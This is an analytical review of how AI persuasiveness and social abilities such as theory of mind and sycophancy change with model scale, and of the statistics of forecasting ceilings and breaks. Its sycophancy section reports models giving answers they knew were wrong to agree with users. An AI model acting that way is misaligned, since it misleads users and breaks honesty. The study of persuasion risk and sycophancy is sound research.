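The same method added only 0.63 points, or about 6%, to models that developers had already tuned. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models give more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variety to choose from. A 51% gain therefore seems doubtful for frontier models, in conversations or in single messages.

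Differences between developers also last longer than a single release. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* ranked Claude first and Grok 4 generally last, and this ranking held in a repeat test in November 2025 with newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The two rounds involved 19,145 people. Grok 4 took part in both, so the older and newer models can each be compared with it. On both issues, the newer models led Grok 4 by more than their predecessors had, although no single change is statistically clear. The newer models may well be more persuasive, but without compute figures nobody can place them on a curve.

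A forecaster could respond by adding a term for post-training:

effect = a + b × log₁₀(compute) + post-training

The equation is hard to use because post-training has no agreed unit. Compute can be estimated years ahead from spending and chip production, but nobody publishes a comparable projection for training methods. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude from the GPT-4o gap that advances in persuasion are more likely to come from new post-training than from scale. Their July 2025 preprint introduced this result with "contrary to popular concerns", a phrase the published abstract omits.

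### Why the two experiments gave different curves

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a slope of 2.90 points per tenfold of parameters for single messages, nearly twice the 1.59 points per tenfold of compute for conversations. Most of the difference comes from measuring scale differently, so it is not good evidence that messages gain more from scale. That would be an odd result, since messages were the format with the apparent ceiling.

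The message slope is 2.90 points per tenfold of compute if developers keep the training data fixed as models grow. It falls to 1.45, as calculated earlier, if they increase the data in step with the parameters. The conversation slopes of 1.59 and 1.83 are between these values.

Plotting the conversation data against parameters makes the comparison more direct. Unweighted lines through the ten uniformly tuned models in the first experiment rise by about 2.8 points per tenfold increase in parameters and 2.2 per tenfold increase in compute. The slopes differ because the Llama models, which include the largest, were trained on far more data than the Qwen models. Either measure alone accounts for about 90% of the variation between the ten models, so the data give little reason to prefer one. The published compute slope of 1.83 is lower than 2.2 because it comes from a weighted regression that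 also includes the second experiment. The same method would probably lower the 2.8 too.

Messages and conversations gain about equally from scale when it is measured in parameters, at 2.9 and 2.8 points per tenfold increase. These slopes don't support the suggestion by Hackenburg and colleagues that conversations could gain more from scale. Nor does a comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-4.5, which had more than five times the compute, clearly support it. Holding a conversation added 2.94 points to the effect of a static message for GPT-4o and 3.60 for GPT-4.5, but the 0.66-point increase is smaller than its standard error. A roughly constant bonus would raise the whole curve without making it steeper.

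Not every experiment has found a bonus. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that messages encouraging people to engage through interaction were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The results from the United Kingdom deserve more weight on this point, because those studies were larger and the bonus appeared in two separate experiments, at several times its standard error in each.

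The remaining disagreement is over the curve's shape, and it is smaller than the labels "a ceiling" and "a steady gain" suggest. In both projects, the preregistered analysis gave a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and a more flexible analysis of models tuned in the same way gave some support for a bend. The message forecast has a ceiling because the researchers extrapolated the best-fitting of five formulas, while the conversation forecast has none because they extrapolated the simpler of two fits that had tied. If they had also chosen the simpler fit for the message data, where squared and cubed terms did not help, their message forecast would have had no ceiling.

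### A rough check on the message ceiling

The conversation experiments included two groups who only read a message, and their results help test the earlier forecast for single messages. GPT-4o's message moved people by 6.1 points and GPT-4.5's by 6.9. The GPT-4o figure comes from people who also answered a survey a month later. The published statement that conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message implies about 7.2 points for GPT-4o, so roughly 7 points is a fair summary for each model.

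Both effects are well below the estimated ceiling of 12 points. This mildly supports the ceiling, since a message effect of 13 or 14 points would have refuted it. But the test is weak, because curves without a ceiling also predict effects below 12 points for messages from these models.

The gap between the two models should be more informative, but it is too uncertain to rule out any of the forecasts. GPT-4.5 had about 5.5 times the estimated compute of GPT-4o. The preregistered message line implies a gain of 1.1 points if data grows in step with parameters and 2.1 if it does not, while the log-logistic curve implies less than 1. The observed gain was 0.8 points, or slightly below zero if GPT-4o's effect was really 7.2, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way.

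Comparing these messages with the earlier American ones is even less reliable. The preregistered line puts a 300-billion-parameter model at about 8.4 points, so GPT-4.5, supposedly with ten times the compute of GPT-4, would seem to be a step backwards. But the two groups of participants lived in different countries and read about different issues, and the 8.4 points is an estimate. Only a repeat of the original experiment with newer models would settle whether messages have stopped improving.

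### Passing the level of expert humans

Language models learn largely from human writing, so their persuasiveness might level off near that of the best human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing people and AI systems on the same task. Participants in the United Kingdom each discussed one of ten policy stances by text, without being told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters among them chose the issues that all the persuaders would argue, and received about eight hours of paid research time.

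| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's effect was about 12.9 points across the experiments, while the highest of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was 9.9 points. In the coaching, 43 of the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This did not significantly improve their results.

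These results rule out a ceiling at the level of human skill, at least for text conversations between strangers. They provide much less evidence about a ceiling set by the listeners, who may resist persuasion beyond some point no matter who is trying to persuade them.

The AI's advantage apparently came from saying more, which matters for extrapolation. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues tested a version that wrote at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The AI seems to have argued no better than a well-prepared human when both had the same space. This may also help to explain why no model in the single-message experiment, which had a 200-word limit, was significantly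 more persuasive than the human writers.

Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the persuasion effect rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of checkable factual claims per conversation. The unconstrained AI made about 37 claims and the constrained version about 12. The constraint reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, a difference of about 2.6 points for each doubling of claims. At that rate, gaining another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims. That would mean reading nearly 6,000 words instead of 1,900 at the AI's usual number of words per claim, in a conversation that already takes 14 minutes. If making more claims is the main way to persuade people, limits on readers' time will slow the gains however much compute grows.

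The earlier conversation experiments suggested that each extra claim added 0.30 points. At that rate, going from 12 to 37 claims would have added 7.5 points, rather than the 4.2 observed. The experiments differ in several ways, but the comparison suggests that each extra claim adds less as the number of claims grows.

It is also uncertain how general the effect of information is. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* tested the same fact-heavy instruction that had worked best in the conversation experiments. The instruction reduced the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 on the share of people taking the AI's side from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to do slightly better with it. Conversations that relied more on named sources and numbers were also no more persuasive than others, although this comparison is only a correlation.

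Most of the gap between the AI's 12.9 points in the contest with experts and the 10.6 points of the 2025 frontier could come from the prompt rather than from newer models. Every model in the contest received the fact-heavy instruction, which in the earlier experiments was about 2 points more persuasive than the average of the eight instructions. Adding those 2 points to 10.6 gives 12.6. The comparison is crude, because the issues and control groups differed and the six AI models included GPT-4o. Still, if the 12.9 were added to the compute curve, a change of prompt could easily be mistaken for a gain from scale.

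### Reasons to expect limits

Hackenburg and colleagues expect conversational AI to become more persuasive in the near future, but they give three reasons the gains may be limited, each of which affects a forecast differently.

They doubt that investment in computing can keep growing at its recent pace. Slower growth in investment would delay the gains without changing the relation between compute and persuasion, so it affects the dates more than the choice of curve.

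They also cite theories of communication in which people have hard psychological limits on how far they can be persuaded. Of their reasons, only this one implies a ceiling in the curve itself. Hackenburg and colleagues used machine learning to find the most persuasive combinations of model, instruction, personalisation and post-training, then measured the effect of 500 conversations predicted to be among the most persuasive. The average effect was 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed with the stance. Any ceiling for conversations with participants like these is therefore probably above 16 points. On the straight line, the average frontier model would need about 2,000 times more compute to reach that level, so psychological limits give no strong reason to expect a bend within the next hundredfold increase in compute.

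Their third reason is that, outside the experiment, few people may choose to spend nine minutes or more discussing politics with a chatbot. In the contest with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues add that differences in reach tend to matter more for mass persuasion than differences in persuasiveness. A straight line fitted to data from paid participants could therefore be correct and still greatly overstate the effect on an election.

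The effects also fade. About 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month after the first experiment. In the contest with experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3) after a median of ten months. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable by then. If the effects of larger models fade at the same rate, the gain of 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute shrinks to about 0.6 after a month and 0.2 after ten months.

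## The case for jumps, reversals and changes of slope

Forecasts of a ceiling and forecasts of steady gains both assume that one smooth formula covers every scale. Some social abilities don't seem to follow such a formula. On tests of whether a model can follow what other people believe, scores have stayed at zero across a wide range of sizes and then risen steeply. On some tests of this kind, larger models do worse than smaller ones. These reversals are better evidence against a single smooth curve than the jumps are, because much of the jumps' sharpness may come from how researchers score the tests.

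### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They concluded that extrapolating from smaller models cannot predict such an ability, since a curve fitted to scores of zero predicts that larger models will also score zero.

The best-known social example is theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people. Psychologists test it in children with false-belief tasks. In one task, a bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn, and a character who has read the label but not looked inside tells a friend what she has found. A child who understands the character is mistaken predicts she will say "chocolate".

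*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) tested 11 language models on 40 newly written tasks. Each task had eight scenarios: a false-belief story, three control stories in which the character knows the truth, and reversed versions of all four. Each scenario had one prompt about the facts and one about the character's belief, and a model solved the task only if it got all 16 prompts right. Models with up to 6.7 billion parameters solved none of the tasks. GPT-3-davinci-002 solved 5%, GPT-3-davinci-003 and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo solved 20% each, and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children.

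Only part of this rise can be attributed to scale. Kosinski lists the same size, 175 billion parameters, for the models that solved 5% and 20%, so something other than parameter count probably explains that gap. The size of GPT-4 is unknown. The evidence for a jump with scale is therefore the rise from 0% at 6.7 billion parameters to 5% to 20% at 175 billion, with no models of intermediate size.

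### How scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that most such jumps come from the choice of metric. In their mathematical model, the error on each token falls smoothly as a power law, so that a model with N parameters picks the correct token with probability

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

where c is a constant and α is negative. If the test gives credit only when all L tokens are right, and errors are independent, the success rate is p^L. The same arithmetic applies to any task with several steps:

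| Success on each step | Success on all 10 steps | Success on all 16 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 3% |
| 85% | 20% | 7% |
| 90% | 35% | 19% |
| 95% | 60% | 44% |
| 98% | 82% | 72% |

Suppose that success on each step of a ten-step task rises by 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, from 80% to 95% over three such increases. A log-linear curve fits these per-step rates exactly. But an analyst who fits a log-linear curve to the first two success rates on the whole task, 11% and 20%, will forecast 38% at the largest scale, where the true figure is 60%.

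Kosinski's scoring rule corresponds to the last column. Under this rule, scores of 5%, 20% and 75% imply success rates of about 83%, 90% and 98% on individual prompts, which is a much more gradual increase. These rates are probably somewhat too high, because a model that misreads a story tends to get several prompts wrong together. The zeros are not very informative, because a model that answered 80% of prompts correctly, with independent errors, would have about a one in three chance of solving none of the 40 tasks.

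Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. When they rescored GPT-3 models' four-digit additions by the number of wrong digits, the jump became a smooth improvement. Using larger test sets, they also found that the small models had been performing above chance all along.

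Other researchers have found jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. Performance improved only after the pre-training loss (the model's error in predicting text) fell below a threshold. This happened whether the researchers measured accuracy, the probability given to the correct answer, or the Brier score, a measure of squared prediction error. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. None of this evidence concerns social tasks. In one study of a social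 task, *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025), accuracy on nested-belief questions instead rose gradually and levelled off above 80% at about 1 billion parameters, with no sharp drop even at 0.08 billion.

Even if the metric objection is right, jumps still matter in practice when only the complete outcome counts. A negotiator may need agreement on all ten clauses of a contract, and a fraudster may need to get a victim through ten steps before any money moves. A rise from 11% to 82% in complete successes is a real jump for them, even if success on each step rose smoothly. Forecasters can fit a curve to success on each step and convert the forecast into success on the whole task, but the conversion magnifies errors. If a forecaster expects 95% success per step but could be off by 2 points either way, the ten-step forecast runs from 48% to 74%.

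This source of jumps matters less for persuasion, because the persuasion effect is an average of ratings and so already includes partial credit. A threshold in task completion could still produce a steep rise among small models.

### Changing the theory-of-mind tests

Researchers soon questioned whether the models that passed false-belief tests were tracking beliefs. As *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Tomer Ullman made small changes that removed the false belief, such as making the bag in the story transparent. GPT-3.5 often passed the original story but failed the altered one. Kosinski replied that Ullman had built the altered stories from only two of the 40 tasks, and that a model might fail because it does not understand transparency. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked for tests of other explanations for the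 models' success, such as learned associations between words.

Kosinski improved his test in response to the criticism, and scores fell. GPT-3-davinci-003 originally solved 90% of the tasks, then 60% after he revised the stories, and 20% once each task also included true-belief controls. GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%. Part of the older model's drop from 60% to 20% may have come from requiring more correct answers per task. If a task needed four correct answers without controls and 16 with them, independent errors alone would lower a 60% score to 13%. Researchers need separate scores for true and false beliefs to find out whether a model simply assumes that characters are mistaken.

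Two studies from 2026 show how much the separate scores matter. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models from five families on 192 short passages. In each passage, someone moves an object while the main character is either present or away, and the model has to predict where the character will look. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. The average model scored 56.4%, the best model 74.5% and people 82.7%, while guessing gives 50%. These results make a log-linear curve look reasonable, and on that curve the best models are about one tenfold increase in parameters away from human accuracy.

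*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on the same passages but separated the two kinds of belief. Larger models did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. The clearest results come from the OLMo 2 family, whose developers publish the training data, so the researchers could check that the data did not contain the test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the end of pre-training. The last row is a simple average of the other four.

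| Character's belief and wording of the question | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, "goes to get the book from the…" | 25 | 4 | 54 | 83 |
| False, "thinks the book is in the…" | 29 | 56 | 94 | 98 |
| True, "goes to get the book from the…" | 77 | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| True, "thinks the book is in the…" | 75 | 69 | 19 | 35 |
| Average | 52 | 57 | 64 | 73 |

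The average rises smoothly, but three of the four rows in it change direction. Researchers call a decline with size inverse scaling, and a decline followed by a recovery U-shaped scaling. The log-linear curve, the power law and the S-curves can't describe a U, because each only rises or only falls. In the fourth row, extrapolating from the three smaller models would have predicted a score close to zero for the 32-billion-parameter model, but it scored 35%. Each cell covers only 48 passages, so that recovery could partly be chance, but the fall from 69% to 19% is unlikely to be.

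Kouwenhoven and colleagues trace the reversals to the word "thinks". People often write "Alex thinks" when Alex may be wrong, so a model can learn to expect a mistaken belief after it, and larger models seem to learn this more strongly. To test this, the researchers measured how the word changes the internal activity of a 7-billion-parameter model. When they added that change to the model's activity on questions without the word, it did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. The result makes their explanation of the reversals plausible.

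Their results also show how much a forecast depends on the axis. Kouwenhoven and colleagues used the number of parameters in billions, not its logarithm, and found that each extra billion raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.05. Going from 32 to 320 billion parameters would multiply the odds by more than a million, effectively a perfect score. The line from Trott and colleagues gives 8 more points for the same increase.

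Broader tests smooth out such reversals. *CogToM* (2026), a benchmark covering many theory-of-mind tasks, found scores of 45% to 55% for the Llama 2 models and above 80% for the leading models of late 2025. Among models of the same family released at about the same time, larger ones did better. But Qwen2.5-7B beat the older and larger Llama-2-13B, so progress over time includes large gains unrelated to size.

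Models may not have a separate ability to reason about false beliefs that switches on at some size. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied mainly a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and found components that track any mismatch between a representation and the current state of the world. They found the same pattern for out-of-date photographs, which involve no minds. If false-belief performance depends mostly on general mechanisms, forecasters have less reason to expect it to jump independently of other abilities, though the researchers do not rule out that models also have some mechanisms specific to beliefs.

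### Sycophancy and the direction of the curve

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, was an early example of a social behaviour that got worse with scale. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes Perez and colleagues' finding that larger language models more often repeated the user's preferred answer. A forecaster who extended that trend would have expected today's models to be extremely sycophantic.

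Later measurements mostly found the opposite, with larger models less sycophantic. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), larger models abandoned correct answers less often when a user stated a wrong opinion. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.96 between sycophancy and the logarithm of parameter count among small models that process images as well as text, but the published significance level implies a sample of only about six models. *SyPS* (2026) found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was the least sensitive to social cues in the prompt, while models of 7 to 14 billion parameters differed widely from one another, which suggests that size is a poor predictor.

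The disagreement may come partly from differences in the test questions. If a question has a correct answer, a larger model is more likely to know it and so have a reason to resist pressure to agree, but knowledge gives it no such reason on matters of opinion. *How Scaling VLMs Trades Cognitive Biases* (2025) found that, in most of the image-and-text models it tested, total sycophancy rose with size while a related failing, deference to authority, fell.

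Sycophancy could also rise and then fall with scale, because it depends on two abilities that may grow at different rates: detecting the user's opinion and resisting it. Suppose a small model detects the opinion 20% of the time and always defers to it, a medium model detects it 80% of the time and defers in three-quarters of those cases, and a large model always detects it but defers only 30% of the time. Both abilities improve with scale, but the rates of sycophancy are 20%, 60% and 30%.

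A comparison of two OpenAI models gives this idea some support. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 never adopted a wrong hint on 100 hard maths problems, while GPT-5.1 did so 8 times. On easier problems GPT-3.5 was sycophantic in 24% to 32% of cases, so its zero on the hard ones doesn't show that it resists pressure. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) explains the result by arguing that a model needs enough ability to build a justification for a wrong answer. But it also examined the 8 failures and found that GPT-5.1 worked out the correct answer, noted that the hint was wrong, and gave the hinted answer anyway. That looks more like compliance than rationalisation. Comparing two models from different generations also can't show whether scale caused the change.

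### Broken power laws

A forecaster who expects changes of slope can build them into the formula. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a curve made of several power laws joined by smooth bends, which they call breaks:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) × ∏ᵢ [1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ)]^(−cᵢfᵢ)

Here x is scale, ∏ᵢ is the product of one bracket for each break, and a is the level that y approaches when improvement runs out. With a set to zero, a power law is a straight line on a log-log plot, where b sets its height and c₀ its initial slope. The minus signs suit error rates, which fall with scale. For an ability that rises with scale, c₀ is negative.

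Each break costs three parameters:

- dᵢ sets the scale at which the break happens.
- cᵢ sets how much the slope changes. A large enough change can turn a rising curve into a falling one.
- fᵢ sets how gradual the change is. With f = 1 the bend spreads over roughly a factor of ten on each side of d, and with f = 0.1 over a factor of about 1.3.

The curve therefore has three parameters with no breaks, six with one break and nine with two breaks, while a log-linear curve has two parameters. In the conversation experiments, a curve with one break would use six parameters to describe only ten uniformly tuned models.

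If the power law in the earlier table of persuasion forecasts had a very sharp break exactly at the frontier, the curve would be unchanged at every smaller scale. At a hundred times the frontier's compute, the curve stays at 10.6 points if the break removes the slope, reaches 15.1 if there is no break, and reaches about 22 if the break doubles the slope. Data from before the break can't distinguish these three forecasts.

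Caballero and colleagues compared their broken power law with four simpler formulas, mostly variants of the power law, by fitting each to results at smaller scales and scoring its forecasts at larger ones. The broken power law forecast best on 69% of 72 image-classification tasks and 75% of 20 language tasks, while the runners-up forecast best on 14% and 10%. This is a strong record, but most of those tests varied the amount of training data, not the size of the model. Using published results for eight sizes of GPT-3, the researchers could forecast the largest model's performance from the other seven on some tasks. On many others, results varied so much between training runs that seven points were far too few. Studies of social abilities across model sizes usually have data this sparse and noisy.

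The formula also can't forecast a sharp break from data that stop well short of it. Caballero and colleagues showed this with models learning four-digit addition, where the break came at about 415 training examples. Even after averaging more than 1,000 training runs per data point, they needed data up to at least 720 examples to forecast the rest of the curve. In a noise-free simulation, they still needed data up to 415, almost exactly at the break. So if persuasion has a sharp break at ten times today's compute, we can't forecast it from today's models. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) makes a related criticism of single-line forecasts, including those from broken power laws. They predict reasonably well but leave out how uncertain the extrapolation is.

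### Several inputs at once

Part of what looks like a break along one axis can come from another input that the chart leaves out. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extend the broken power law to several inputs, such as parameters, training data and training steps. With two inputs and one break, its core is

y = b·x₁^(−c₁)·x₂^(−c₂) × [1 + (x₁^(g₁)·x₂^(g₂)/d)^(1/f)]^(−f)

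The break now falls wherever x₁^(g₁)·x₂^(g₂) equals d, so its position on one axis depends on the other input. If x₁ is parameters and x₂ is training tokens, the curve for a model family trained on more data can bend at a different model size. This could complicate the persuasion data, because the Llama and Qwen families were trained on different amounts of data. The added realism requires more fitted parameters, with four per break for two inputs and five for three.

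The full formula adds limits on the best and worst possible scores, and "bottleneck" terms for cases in which one scarce input holds back performance however much the others grow. Other terms let performance get worse, for example when a model trains too many times on the same data, so the formula can describe some reversals that a plain scaling law can't.

The unified law gave the best forecasts at held-out larger scales for 61% of 23 image tasks and 89% of 9 language tasks. Simplified versions of it were best on the remaining tasks, and two established formulas were best on none. With enough breaks, each simplified version can in principle approximate the same curves as the unified law, so the unified law's advantage came from its built-in assumptions about how neural networks usually behave, not from greater flexibility.

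There is little evidence so far of how well the unified law forecasts social abilities. The closest test is an average over several common-sense benchmarks, one of which, SIQA, covers social situations. The law forecast that average best for one type of network and came a close second for another. Applying it to persuasion would require a number for every input, including post-training. The researchers also found, as before, that they needed data close to a break to forecast past it.

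## Whether a ceiling can be seen before it is reached

Forecasters need data close to a break before they can extrapolate past it, and they face a similar problem with a ceiling. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues argue in *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) that S-curves usually fit past data well but forecast badly unless the data cover both sides of the inflection point. If they are right, the data may not be enough to establish either the 12-point ceiling for single messages or the absence of a ceiling for conversations.

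### Growth and damping

An S-curve combines a process that drives growth with another that holds it back. Sandberg and colleagues write this as

y′ = k · H(y) · y

Here y′ is the rate at which y grows, k is the initial growth rate, and H(y) is a damping term that falls from 1 to 0 as y approaches the ceiling L. For a logistic curve, H(y) = 1 − y/L. Sandberg and colleagues model growth over time, but the same equation describes a log-logistic curve of persuasion if the logarithm of compute replaces time.

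While y is small, H is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. An analyst can estimate k from such data because y′/y is roughly k. The ceiling affects the data only through H. When y is at 5% of its ceiling, H is 0.95, so the analyst has to detect growth that is one-twentieth slower than it would be with no ceiling.

In principle, three perfect measurements are enough to find the ceiling of a logistic curve, because the curve has three parameters. Suppose the measurements are 5, 14 and 35, at equal intervals. The only logistic curve through them has a ceiling of 140. If the third measurement were 36, the ceiling would be 187, and if it were 34, the ceiling would be 111. At 39.2, the three points lie on an exponential curve, which has no ceiling. An error of 3% in one measurement can move the estimate by a third.

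This example assumes that the process really is logistic, which is often the weakest assumption. Sandberg and colleagues consider a different damping term:

H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

With this term, nothing slows growth until y reaches half the ceiling, and then H falls linearly to 0. Two such processes with the same starting point and growth rate but ceilings of 20 and 200 follow the same path until y reaches 10. No amount of data below 10 can distinguish them, even without noise. An analyst could still fit a logistic curve to those data and estimate a ceiling, but the estimate would come from the choice of formula. Sandberg and colleagues call this result "spurious certainty".

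Reaching the inflection point doesn't fully settle where the ceiling is either. They plot four curves that are identical up to an inflection point at 0.5, after which damping slows them at different rates. Their ceilings are 1, 0.83, 0.75 and 0.67, but an analyst who assumed a symmetric curve would predict 1 for all four.

Damping can stay hidden for ordinary reasons, such as differences between groups of people. In one simulation, a disease spreads through a small group and a large one. In one version, 80% of the large group is immune. In the other, nobody in that group is immune, but infected people take ten days to become infectious. The two case counts are indistinguishable for about 18 days and then diverge sharply. Something similar could happen with persuasion. If larger models at first gain mainly by moving people with weak opinions, the early results would contain little information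 about how far people with strong opinions can move.

Statisticians call a parameter structurally identifiable if unlimited perfect data would determine it, and practically identifiable if the available data do. Some ceilings are structurally but not practically identifiable. *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* proves that perfect case counts would determine the final size of an epidemic that follows a generalised logistic curve. With real data, the final size may still be very uncertain. *Think before you fit* (2025), a review of identifiability in biology, warns that weakly identifiable parameters can make predictions beyond the range of the data unreliable.

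### When measurements start to reveal the ceiling

Fisher information measures how sharply the probability of the data changes when a parameter changes. For measurements with a constant amount of noise, it depends on the square of the curve's sensitivity to that parameter. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* gives the sensitivity of a logistic curve to its ceiling, with the starting value and growth rate held fixed. The formula simplifies to

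∂y/∂L = (y/L)² × (1 − e^(−kt))

The last factor soon gets close to 1, so the sensitivity is roughly the square of the fraction of the ceiling already reached. Suppose the ceiling is 100 and we raise it to 110. The predicted value rises by 0.1 where y was about 10, by 2.5 where it was about 50, and by 8 where it was about 90. Because information depends on the square of the sensitivity, a measurement at 90% of the ceiling gives as much information about the ceiling as about 6,500 measurements at 10%.

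The sensitivity to the growth rate is t × y × (1 − y/L), which shrinks towards zero as y nears the ceiling, L. Sandberg and colleagues report that Daly, Gavaghan and colleagues (2018), in *Inference-based assessment of parameter identifiability*, found the same pattern in a sigmoid growth model. Early data were sensitive to the growth rate and largely insensitive to the ceiling, and this reversed as the curve passed its inflection point.

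*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* estimates the growth rate and ceiling of a logistic curve, based on coral regrowth, from 30 simulated measurements. When the measurements came only from early and middle times, the confidence region for the ceiling was extremely wide, even though the analysts knew the starting value, the amount of noise and the correct formula, which real forecasters rarely know.

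Sandberg and colleagues simulated a situation closer to a forecaster's. They sampled a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 at five moments before its inflection point and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. They then estimated the ceiling by Bayesian updating, which combines the data with a prior, a range of values judged plausible beforehand. Over 500 repeats, the estimate averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. They conclude that knowing the growth rate improves the estimate.

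The result is less encouraging than these averages make it look. The prior spread the ceiling evenly between 0 and 2, so an analyst with no data could have guessed its average, 1, which is the correct answer and better than 0.88. Three of the five true values were below 0.05, the size of the noise, so those measurements contained very little signal. Knowing the growth rate brought the average closer to 1 but made individual estimates more scattered, with a standard deviation of 0.19 instead of 0.14. As a result, the typical error of a single estimate was about 0.19 with the growth rate known and 0.18 without it. Forecasters get only one run of history, so the error of a single estimate matters more to them than the average of 500.

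Estimates of a ceiling can improve quickly once growth has clearly slowed. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* looks back at the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto. Using data up to 25 May, a day after the turning point of the second wave, the fitted curve levelled off at 223 cases, with an interval from 200 to 247. With twelve more days of data, it levelled off at 248.5, with a much narrower interval from 247 to 250. But the first interval did not quite include the later estimate, and the method detected each of the outbreak's three turning points only 5 to 10 days after it had happened.

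### Two predictable errors

Sandberg and colleagues find that S-curves fitted too early tend to err by placing the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. In a simulated epidemic whose inflection point came at about day 20, the estimate kept moving later with the date of the forecast until the real inflection point arrived.

For a logistic curve, misjudging the inflection point and misjudging the ceiling are the same error, because the inflection point is at half the ceiling. If growth is about to slow, the ceiling must be about twice the present level. Early data give no evidence of the ceiling's scale except the current level, and one standard way of expressing ignorance about an unknown quantity gives even odds that the ceiling is above or below twice that level. In practice, Sandberg and colleagues have often seen true ceilings that were far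 higher. They advise treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that damping is strong early and weakens later.

The message ceiling doesn't look like a simple case of this bias. The preregistered line puts a 300-billion-parameter model at about 8.4 points, and twice that is nearly 17, well above the estimated ceiling of 12. On a logarithmic axis, a log-logistic curve with a ceiling of 12 has its inflection point at 6 points, near the middle of the range that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. Their estimate therefore uses data from both sides of the supposed inflection point and is better founded than most early forecasts. It is still unclear whether the bend on the upper side is real.

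Oil production is the classic example of the bias. In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, modelled the total oil extracted as a logistic curve, so that annual production would rise and then fall symmetrically. He assumed a world total of 1,250 billion barrels, with production peaking at 12.5 billion barrels a year in about 2000. According to *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil*, annual production exceeded his peak figure in 1966, the total extracted passed his ceiling in 2011, and production was 35 billion barrels a year and still rising in 2016.

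The method still failed with more data. The same critique refits the logistic curve to production data up to 2016. The fit looks very good, with a typical error of about 20 billion barrels in a total production of 1,423 billion. It implies a ceiling of 1,922 billion barrels and a production peak in 2001. But oil companies and governments already had proven reserves of 1,707 billion barrels, which, added to past production, put the ceiling at 3,130 billion at least. A second way of fitting the same formula to the same data gave an even lower ceiling of 1,740 billion.

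Proven reserves include only oil that producers can extract with current technology at a profit, and they had grown by about 29 billion barrels a year since 1980. So the ceiling was moving, and a logistic curve with a constant L cannot represent that. The ceiling on persuasion may also move as developers improve prompting and post-training.

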